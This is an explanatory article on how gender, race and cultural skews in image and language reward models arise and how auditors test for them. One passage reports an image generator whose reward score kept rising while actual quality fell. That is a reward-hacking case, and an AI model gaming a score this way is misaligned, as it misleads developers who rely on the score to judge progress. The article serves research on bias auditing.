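# How demographic bias in reward models reaches the image and language generators trained on them

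## What reward models are and how they steer a generator

A reward model scores the output of a generator (an image, video or language model), and the score stands in for human preference or quality. Developers use the score to filter, steer, train or evaluate the generator. Generators often depict or discuss people, so reward models score those depictions and descriptions. A demographic skew is a systematic difference in the scores, or in how often groups appear in the output, that follows gender, race or another group trait rather than the requested quality.

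*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital" in an audit of image reward models. The prompt leaves the doctor's gender, age and race open. Suppose a generator returns four pictures, equally sharp and equally faithful to the prompt, and a reward model scores them 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The two highest-scoring pictures show men and the other two show women. A website that displays only the highest-scoring picture will show a man. If a developer who only wants better pictures trains the generator to raise its score, the generator learns to make more pictures like the first and fewer like the last. After enough rounds of training, it produces mostly pictures of men for prompts that don't mention gender.

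### Learning a score from preference pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A rater sees two outputs for one prompt and picks one, and nobody writes down a score. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each output a number r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

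The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a value close to 1. Among the four doctors, the first picture should beat the second with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55 and the last with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices likely. In the standard version, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out for images, training minimises the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.44 if the rater picked the first doctor over the last, and 1.04 if the rater picked the last. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together.

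Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The formula can be rearranged to give the difference between two scores as r(a) − r(b) = log(P / (1 − P)). If raters who compare otherwise equal pictures pick the male doctor 55 times in 100, the best-fitting difference is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. A reward model that learns this difference has fitted its data correctly, since the loss does not distinguish a preference for good lighting from a preference for male doctors. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that the resulting score compresses many preferences into one number that is hard to interpret.

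Some developers ask raters to score each output on an absolute scale instead of comparing pairs. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on pairs and another on scores from 1 to 5, and found that the one trained on scores led the generator to produce better images. The report on another image and video system, *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), instead treats comparison as the more robust way to use a reward model.

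### The families of reward model

The oldest family of reward models still in wide use is based on CLIP, a network that maps images and text to vectors in one space, so that an image is close to a caption that fits it. CLIP learned this from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed scoring an image and caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which requires no human reference caption.

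PickScore and HPS keep CLIP's structure but are retrained on human choices. To collect the choices for PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app, described in *Pick-a-Pic*, where people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. For the second version of HPS, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to rank pictures from several generators. The LAION aesthetics predictor, from the non-profit LAION, is simpler. It applies a linear formula to CLIP's image vector and does not use the prompt, so its score for a picture of a doctor depends only on how the picture looks, including how the person looks.

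*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented its model, also called ImageReward, as the first general-purpose preference model for text-to-image generation. The model is built on BLIP, an image-text network, rather than CLIP. It combines features from the prompt and picture before a small network produces the score, whereas CLIP encodes the two separately and compares them at the end.

CLIP-style scorers tend to treat a prompt as a bag of words, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get similar scores. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) use that example in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* to argue for scoring with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input and can answer questions about them. To compute their VQAScore, they ask the VLM "Does this figure show…?", with the prompt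 filled in, and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

Other developers retrain a VLM on preference pairs, as *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) did for the third version of HPS. A third option is to prompt a VLM as a judge. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested such judges in two set-ups. In one, the judge saw one picture at a time. In the other, it saw both together and wrote an analysis before giving its verdict. In *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a list of weighted criteria for the prompt, then marks both pictures on each criterion and adds up the weighted marks.

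A vision-language model can lose some of its ability to match captions to images when it is trained on preferences. Su and colleagues gave reward models one image and two captions, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. On Winoground, where the two captions use the same words in a different order, PickScore reached 54.6% and HPSv2 54.2%. A Qwen VLM reached 83.4% before preference training, but HPSv3, which they describe as a preference-trained version of it, reached only 66.9%. They attribute the drop to the training data. The two pictures in a preference pair usually differ in style and polish as well as in content, so a network can predict most choices from the polish. This matters for demographic skew because a reward model that relies on surface appearance can also rely on the appearance of people, though Su and colleagues did not test this.

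| Reward model | Built on | Human judgements behind it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of a public web app | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by a team of 57 contractors | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons by annotators from a data company | Xu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen VLM | 1.17 million comparisons by annotators and Midjourney users | Ma and colleagues |

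Reward models for text are built the same way, starting from a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and fit the resulting model to pairs of answers. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this construction. Many teams download a finished reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, trains a language model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model that other developers built. Any skew in that reward model would reach every generator trained against it.

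### Five uses of the score

Before training an image generator, developers can use a score to choose its training data, leaving out images that fall below a threshold. LAION ran its aesthetics predictor over 5.86 billion captioned web images and released sets of the English-captioned ones, with about 1.2 billion images scoring 4.5 or more and about 625,000 scoring 6.5 or more. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on this material. Developers can also use one scoring model to select training data for another. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetics predictor over web photographs and kept the top 10% of each category.

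The easiest way to use a score with an existing generator is best-of-N, in which the generator makes N outputs for a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The generator does not change. Xu and colleagues use ImageReward to select one image out of 64, and in a test by Kirstain and colleagues, human raters chose PickScore's selection over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The method improves quality, but a user who asks for a picture of a doctor sees only the selected image and not who appeared in the others.

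Noise optimisation searches where best-of-N only selects. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different doctor. ReNO, the method that Abdel Magid and colleagues use as their probe, computes which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + η ∇[K(ε(t)) + λ R(G(ε(t), p), p)].

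Here ε is the noise, G the generator with its weights frozen, p the prompt, R the reward model, η the step size, λ the weight on the reward, and K a regularisation term on the noise. Researchers can watch how the picture changes as the score rises, including changes that nobody requested. *NoisEasier* (2026) applies this method to video with several reward models at once. It reports that VLM-based rewards push videos towards static content, and adds a reward for motion to counter this.

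Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so the effect stays for every later prompt. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β KL(generator ‖ base model),

where x is the output for prompt c and the base model is the generator as it was before the reward model was applied to it. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the generator drifts from the base model. A smaller β lets the reward move it further.

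Methods differ in how they steer the generator. ReFL, from the ImageReward paper, sends the gradient of the score back into the generator at a random late denoising step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and fits the generator to the preference pairs, so a skew in the pairs can reach the generator directly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides by the standard deviation. The four doctors then get +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the update makes outputs with positive values more likely. They would get the same values if every gap between their scores were ten times smaller. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to current image generators by adding randomness to an otherwise deterministic sampling process. DiffusionNFT instead uses the noising process,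 adding noise to finished outputs and training the network towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones.

Finally, developers use reward models to evaluate generators. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for this after finding that its rankings of generators correlated at 0.917 with those of human judges, while those of an older measure, the Fréchet inception distance, correlated at −0.900. But if developers train and evaluate a generator with the same reward model, any skew the generator picks up from that model will look like progress. The score can also rise without the images improving. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) optimised the image generator FLUX.2-dev against a single preference reward, and the score kept rising while the actual quality levelled off and then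 fell.

### What current image and video systems use

Developers who publish their methods have largely moved from CLIP to VLMs as reward models. ByteDance used CLIP for Seedream 2.0 and replaced it with VLMs for Seedream 3.0 (ByteDance Seed, *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025). The reward is the probability that the VLM assigns to "Yes", and ByteDance scaled these VLMs from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. Tencent trains its image model with a variant of GRPO against proprietary reward models (*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025).

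Xu and colleagues at Qwen use three fine-tuned VLMs for text-to-image generation. One scores how well the picture matches the prompt, one scores its aesthetics, and one scores portraits. The annotation guide for the portrait model focuses on "facial attractiveness" and realistic skin and hair. The system scores faces by design, so the annotators' views about whose faces are attractive may affect the faces it generates.

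Video generators follow the same pattern. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) combines a vision-language model that scores basic fidelity, a motion reward model, and an aesthetic reward model that scores only keyframes, so an image reward model's tendencies can pass into video. The reward model also limits what the generator can learn. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), visual and motion quality rose sharply, but prompt fidelity improved only modestly, which the developers attribute to an inaccurate reward for it.

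Older scorers are still in use. In 2026, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with PickScore as one of two preference rewards. The other was their own 27-billion-parameter VLM, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare generators. They also used a VLM judge to answer yes-or-no checklists about each picture. Audits of PickScore are therefore still relevant to current practice, but many production systems are trained with private judges that outsiders cannot download and test.

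### Two kinds of skew, and what a synthetic person's gender is

The doctor example shows a skew in which the score changes with the perceived group of the person pictured or the group a text mentions. Chen and colleagues test for this by editing a picture of someone in one occupation to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion. They expect an unbiased judge to give every version the same score. That standard fits prompts that don't specify the person's demographics, but if a prompt asks for a female doctor, the score should depend on gender.

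A reward model can favor the language and preferences of some of the generator's users over those of others. It may score a sound answer lower because the user's dialect differs from that of the raters, or rank pictures by the taste of a narrow group. This bias can occur even when the output doesn't depict a person. Taylor and colleagues trace the ratings behind the LAION aesthetics predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and the resulting bias in its scores applies to landscapes as much as to portraits.

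A reward model can be biased in which people it favors in images and in whose preferences it reflects. Each bias can contribute to the other, as when raters' ideas of beauty determine which faces score well, but the two need different tests and different fixes. Comparing scores for matched pictures of male and female doctors can reveal a bias in who is depicted, but it cannot show whether the model fits users whose taste no rater shared. Correcting the bias in who is depicted would not help those users.

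Unlike a photographed doctor, who could state her own gender and ancestry, a generated doctor has only perceived attributes, meaning the gender or race that a viewer or a classifier reads into the picture. When an audit finds that optimisation turned a woman into a man, it means that the label changed between the first picture and the last. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of maleness will count shorter hair as a change of gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such labels force complex identities into discrete categories. Perceived attributes are still the right thing to measure when studying stereotypes, because ordinary viewers also have only the picture to judge by.

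Captions of real photographs are another option, but they also have gaps. Taylor and colleagues count identity words in captions, and note that captions may not mention that someone is white because people treat whiteness as the default.

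## Where demographic skew enters a reward model

A reward model can acquire a demographic skew before anyone applies it to a generator. Developers start from a pretrained network that has learned associations from web data. They then collect ratings from particular people, on particular prompts and images, and fit a single scoring function to all the ratings.

### The pretrained network

PickScore and HPSv2 both began as large CLIP networks from the open project OpenCLIP. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on preferences for only 4,000 steps, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 for the same number of steps and updated only the later layers of the network. The LAION aesthetics predictor does not retrain CLIP. If CLIP places pictures of one group closer to certain words, all three reward models start with that association.

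To find out where such associations come from, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that OpenCLIP used to train several networks. Their automatic pipeline found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify. It labelled about 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group, and gave no race label to more than half. The race labels are partly a matter of opinion, since human annotators did not always agree on them. The classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 against 0.654, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

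Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with the networks. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images whose captions contained the word and that showed only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They measured CLIP's own leaning for the same word c as

d(c) = (mean cos(F, c) − mean cos(M, c)) / s,

where F and M are sets of pictures of women and men, cos is the cosine similarity between a picture and the word, and s is the standard deviation of that similarity over all the pictures. A straight-line fit on the share of women in the data explained between 57% and 71% of the variance in CLIP's leaning, depending on the test pictures. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion it explained 63% and 64%. This is a correlation, since the team did not retrain CLIP on rebalanced data. The results for race were inconclusive because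 the categories rarely occurred with people who weren't white.

A group can be common in the training data and still be described negatively. Men outnumber women in LAION-400M, but 33% of the captions on men's pictures had negative sentiment, compared with 21% for women's. Captions with crime-related words appeared on pictures of men 57% more often than men's share of the data would predict. By the same measure, they appeared 206% more often for people perceived as Middle Eastern, 51% more often for Black people, and 22% less often for white people. A network trained on this data could treat a man as the default person and still associate women with more pleasant things.

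Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found the second of these associations in CLIP. They measured which groups lie closer to pleasant words and images in 131 CLIP networks, and on average women were closer than men. Race and age were less predictable. When the tests compared pictures of people with words, as a CLIP-style scorer does, pictures of African Americans and older people were closer to pleasant words on average, against the usual stereotype. A reward model built on CLIP therefore doesn't necessarily score Black people lower, so each model has to be tested.

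The training data predicted the strength of these associations better than any other factor. Neither the architecture nor the size of the network or dataset had a significant effect. Networks trained on data that another neural network had filtered for quality showed the strongest associations, 0.608 standardised units above those of networks trained on the baseline dataset. Ghate and colleagues conclude that quality filtering makes social bias worse. But their regression pools all the tests, including some that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, so part of the increase may come from networks that have learned better what people find pleasant.

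CLIP's associations can matter for reward models because both involve ranking images against a text. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces these associations from measurements of CLIP's internal representations to image retrieval, where a system returns the pictures closest to a query. Best-of-N sampling similarly ranks a generator's outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

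The clearest evidence that a reward model keeps the biases of the network it was built from comes from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favored words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

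Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Another group's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the starting network, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models assign to words, before any preference training.

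These experiments tested values, not demographic groups, and covered only text. They show that training on preference data doesn't fully erase what the starting network learned, at least at the dataset sizes common for open reward models. HPSv3 was trained on more comparisons than any reward model in these experiments, and it is an open question how many of its Qwen network's associations survived.

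### What the LAION aesthetics predictor keeps

The audit of the LAION aesthetics predictor by Taylor and colleagues is the most detailed study of a single image scorer. They examined three collections: the roughly 1.2 billion web images that LAION had kept because they scored at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. In each, they looked at which images scored 6.5 or more, a threshold researchers often use to select high-quality images.

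For the web images, they counted identity words in captions and computed pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 images from a collection of 1,000,000, and 20,000 images in the collection have captions containing the word "woman". If the filter's choices were unrelated to that word, it would keep one in a thousand of those 20,000 images, or 20. If it keeps 40, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it keeps 10, the PMI is about −0.69.

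"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words, so captions containing them passed the filter more often than expected by chance. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher PMI than words for Jews and Muslims. Words for Asian and African people had higher PMI than words for Latino, Caucasian and European people.

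The finding about women rests on 15,706 captions in the 6.5 set, so sampling error isn't the problem, but several other results rest on very few captions. The set contains 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". The search terms for white and for Latino people both have a PMI of −0.95, but those for white people occur in 9,617 of the kept captions and those for Latino people in 26. Ten more captions with the Latino terms would have moved their PMI to about −0.6.

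Captions are also a weak record of who is in a picture. The 15,706 captions make up about 2.5% of the 6.5 set, which must contain many women whose captions don't use the word. A caption with the word "gay" may describe a flag or a poster. The low figure for white people is particularly hard to interpret, because captions often don't mention whiteness and the search term also matches white dresses and flowers. Taylor and colleagues compared images above 6.5 with images above 4.5, so their figures don't measure whom the 4.5 cutoff had already removed from LAION's full collection.

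Even the well-supported result for women has more than one explanation. The 6.5 set draws heavily on sites such as 500px and DeviantArt, where independent photographers and artists show their work. If those sites carry more portraits of women, a predictor that gave their images high scores only for lighting and polish would also keep more pictures of women. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need pictures that differ in the subject's gender and little else.

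Only 177 of the 249,351 museum images scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
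| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

At the museum-wide rate, about nine Islamic and nine Egyptian images would have passed, so chance is unlikely to explain why none did. But the same rate predicts about 27 images of European sculpture and decorative arts, and only one passed. Greek and Roman art, a prominent tradition in the West, has the lowest median score. The predictor evidently scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Sixty of the 177 images are Japanese woodblock prints, most of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Comparing paintings across cultures would show how much of the cultural gap remains when the medium is the same.

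In WikiArt, which contains only visual art, the predictor gives realistic works higher scores. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or above. Of 214 street scenes and other works by Édouard Cortès, 208 reached that score, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor reproduces the male gaze of Western art, in which painters show women for the pleasure of a male viewer. The caption results fit that reading, but the nude paintings fit it less well, since only 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5. The preference for realistic scenes is better supported than any single account of how the predictor treats women.

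### Who supplied the predictor's ratings

Taylor and colleagues carried out a trace ethnography of the predictor, reconstructing how it was built from a blog post, code and data repositories, a paper, and an unlisted video that they found through LAION's public chat server. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He chose its architecture by looking at the results, and used each of three rating datasets once because that suited his "subjective taste".

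The largest dataset, AVA, supplied about 60% of the images. It comes from an English-language photography contest site, where members rated each other's pictures between 2002 and 2012. Each image has about 210 ratings. The second, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, supplied 34%. Its 294 raters were AI enthusiasts who scored generated images, and the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. The third, LAION-Logos, supplied the remaining 6%, with ratings from 18 volunteers. In the two smaller datasets, only one person rated the typical image.

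The documentation describes where the ratings came from better than who gave them. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions warns that its volunteers were largely Western, educated and rich, but they were not surveyed. For the contest site, Taylor and colleagues infer a mostly Western membership from the site's language and the fact that less than a third of the world was online at the time. They also describe the predictor as designed to one man's taste. That is fair for the choice of data and architecture, but most of the scores came from about 54 million contest votes.

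The datasets don't measure the same thing, either. Contest members judged how well a photograph fit a theme, such as skyscapes, and gave lower scores in contests with grim themes, such as fear. The AI enthusiasts judged each image by itself. Training treated both kinds of score as one scale, so a portrait could be rated lower because its contest had a grim theme.

This history makes it plausible that the raters' tastes caused the skew in the audit, but CLIP could also have caused it, since CLIP networks already tend to place women closer to pleasant things. Retraining the predictor on ratings from a different population, with the same CLIP network, would help separate the two explanations.

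### Who rated the images for preference models

Newer preference datasets vary widely in their records of who contributed. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues collected choices from 6,394 people recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the paper does not report their age, gender, country or ethnicity. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that the users' preferences may include biases. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for training image generators on preferences, uses the dataset's second version, which has 851,293 pairs.

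Wu and colleagues give the fullest account of their raters. The 57 contractors who rated images for HPSv2 included 32 women and 25 men. Fifty were 35 or younger, and 50 had been to college or university. The published breakdown covers gender, age, education and employment, but not nationality or ethnicity. The contractors were paid 20 yuan an hour, which suggests they worked in China. A gender balance among raters doesn't guarantee balanced choices, because women and men could share the same idea of what a doctor or an attractive face looks like.

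Most of ImageReward's raters had at least a college education, but how raters were selected may matter as much as their background. For the test set, Xu and colleagues chose prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, so the reported accuracy partly measures agreement with the researchers' taste.

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs, and accepted only annotators who agreed with the artists on at least 16 of 20 sampled pairs. This test screens out careless workers, but also careful ones whose taste differs from the artists'. For images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, the team used the choices of Midjourney's users instead of annotators' judgments.

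### The prompts and images they saw

Raters comparing two pictures can express a preference about gender only if the pictures differ in gender. Suppose a generator draws a man for 90% of requests for a doctor. If it draws each picture independently, 81% of pairs show two men, 18% show one man and one woman, and 1% show two women. Fewer than one pair in five can therefore give the reward model direct information about gender preferences. If the generator also draws women doctors less well because its training data included fewer of them, raters may choose the pictures of men for their better-drawn hands and faces, and the reward model could learn to prefer men even if the raters had no interest in gender.

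This worry is realistic because the candidates come from generators with skews of their own. The images in Pick-a-Pic come from versions of Stable Diffusion and a model fine-tuned from it, and Girrbach and colleagues traced most of the gender skew in two early versions of Stable Diffusion to the web data used to train them. Pick-a-Pic's interface may add to the effect. After each choice, the app keeps the winning picture and replaces the loser, so one popular picture can win several pairs in a row.

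Skew can also enter through the prompts. Wu and colleagues took most of theirs from DiffusionDB, a database of prompts written by users of Stable Diffusion. About 15% of those prompts mention the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. To remove this kind of stylistic bias, the team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. The rewriting could also change who the picture was supposed to show. In one of their examples, the original prompt was for a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford, but the rewritten version mentions only a Star Wars character. The team reports no sign that ChatGPT introduced a systematic bias, but acknowledges that it might have.

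Repeated prompts give some requests extra weight. Wu and colleagues report that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues reduced this problem for PickScore by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred. A developer who trains directly on the pairs has to make the same correction.

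### One score for many people

Even a representative group of raters can produce a reward model that serves some of them badly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer picture A to picture B four times out of five, and the other 30% prefer B just as often. Overall, A wins with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Fitted to the minority's ratings alone, the model would score A lower than B by 1.39. A system that displays the higher-scoring picture will always show A, even to the minority.

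Two annotators for ImageReward agreed on 65.3% of image pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement comes from inattention, and averaging it away is useful. HPSv2 predicted the choices in its test set with 83.3% accuracy, while one person predicted another's with 78.1%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned a general tendency. But some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in taste, which can't be distinguished from inattention in most datasets. In HPSv2's training data, for example, one annotator ranked each group of four images, and that ranking became six comparisons.

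Common ways of cleaning the data treat disagreement as error. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements for each annotated pair, enough to study differences between raters, but trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. The model also predicts a mean and a spread for each score, so that uncertain pairs count for less, but the spread doesn't show whose opinions differ. The LAION predictor loses similar information by averaging contest votes. AVA's creators had found that photographs with divided votes were often unconventional, and averaging gives such a photograph the same score as a dull one that everyone rates in the middle.

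Some developers fit a separate reward to each user instead. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this using Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers. It takes the 631 users with the most pairs, sets aside 50 pairs from each for testing and trains on the remaining pairs. This approach needs a long history from each person, so it favors heavy users. Because the identifiers link choices to a person but not to demographic records, researchers can't use them to tell whether women and men, or people in different countries, wanted different pictures.

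## Ways to audit a reward model and what each can miss

An auditor can look for demographic skew in the preference data, in the reward model's scores, in its internal features, or in the generator's output before and after the reward model is used to steer it. These measurements support different conclusions about cause. Skew in the preference data doesn't prove that the reward model learned it, and skew in the generator's output may have been there before any reward model was used.

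### Counting preferences in the data

The simplest check is to find preference pairs in which one picture shows a man and the other a woman, and count how often raters chose each. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Preferences to Prejudice* for Pick-a-Pic and for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. They kept pairs that involved one of 42 everyday actions, such as baking or driving, and used three VLMs to label the people in the pictures. That left 28,783 pairs in HPDv2 and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic, but only 26 of the actions in HPDv2 and 18 in Pick-a-Pic had usable pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other.

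Counting only the pictures that raters preferred would be misleading, because men may appear in 80% of those pictures and also in 80% of the rejected ones. Even counting how often raters preferred the man in pairs that show one man and one woman wouldn't explain their choices, since the pictures also differ in lighting and polish.

To test whether preferences cause a skew in the reward model, researchers have to change the preferences and retrain it. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models from the same CLIP network on the same pictures. In one dataset the man won every man-woman pair, and in the other the woman did, so any systematic difference between the two models must come from those labels. The experiment shows that preferences can create a skew. But real raters are never so one-sided, so it doesn't show how much of the skew in PickScore, for example, came from its users and how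 much from CLIP.

### Matched pictures

Auditors can also test the scores directly, but ordinary photographs make a poor test. If the younger people in them smile more, a model that scores smiling faces higher will appear biased toward the young. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that such differences could distort audits of CLIP. The study measured how closely CLIP matched synthetic faces to descriptions such as "a friendly person". Changing a face's expression altered the match more than changing its age did, and changing the lighting altered it about as much as changing the age did.

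A counterfactual set avoids this problem by changing the demographic attribute while holding expression, lighting and setting as constant as possible. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of such sets to audit image reward models.

| Collection | Made with | What varies | Pictures per matched set | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFace | A face generator | 3 races and 2 genders, then age, expression, lighting and pose | 6 before the further variations | 18,000 in the version Hausladen and colleagues used |
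| SocialCounterfactuals | Stable Diffusion | Two at a time from 6 races, 2 genders and 5 physical characteristics | 10 to 30 | 170,832 |
| PAIRS | Midjourney | 2 races and 2 genders, in 50 scenes | 4 | 200 |

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) created the faces in CausalFace for *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. Their generator makes each face from a vector of numbers. They sampled 100,000 faces, labelled them with a race and gender classifier, and fitted a flat boundary between one group's vectors and another's. Moving a vector straight across the boundary changes the perceived race or gender, ideally with little change to anything else. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces this way, and nine people rated each attribute of every image to check that the changes had worked. Hausladen and colleagues still found small differences in brightness between the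 groups, which could affect a scorer's output.

For SocialCounterfactuals, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated whole scenes from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They shared part of the generator's internal state across the captions so that only the described person should change. They made 100 candidates for each set and filtered them, partly by checking whether CLIP could recognise the intended race and gender. In a sample, this check raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. But it also removed sets in which CLIP had trouble distinguishing the groups, which complicates audits of CLIP-style scorers because they may react more strongly to the remaining pictures than to ordinary ones.

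Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, made PAIRS by asking Midjourney for variations of one scene, such as a person cooking dinner, until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They checked the images by hand and accepted small differences in the background. They argue that it is also a problem if such differences increase a model's bias. That is a good argument if an auditor wants to know whether people get unequal treatment, but it doesn't help the auditor find out what the model responded to.

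Because the auditor chooses the pictures, a score gap within a matched set must come from a difference between them. It is hard to tell which difference caused the gap, especially when testing for racial bias.

### Why race has no strict counterfactual

A strict counterfactual would change only one attribute, but viewers infer race from several, including skin tone, hair texture and face shape. If an editor darkens only the skin, viewers may not see the person as Black. If the editor also changes the hair and features, the audit can't separate a preference about race from a preference about hairstyles. There is no correct list of changes, because race is a social category. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that true counterfactuals for race are not well defined, and that their matched pictures also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and backgrounds.

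An audit can also vary a single measurable feature instead of race. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in each picture in small steps, changing nothing else. On 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, the LAION aesthetics predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, it generally scored the unedited picture above both lighter and darker versions, with only a slight lean towards lighter skin.

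Xu then applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. For the LAION predictor and PickScore, the penalty was about as large as before, so on real photographs these two scorers mostly penalised the editing itself. An auditor who had tested only darker skin could have reported the penalty as a skin-tone preference.

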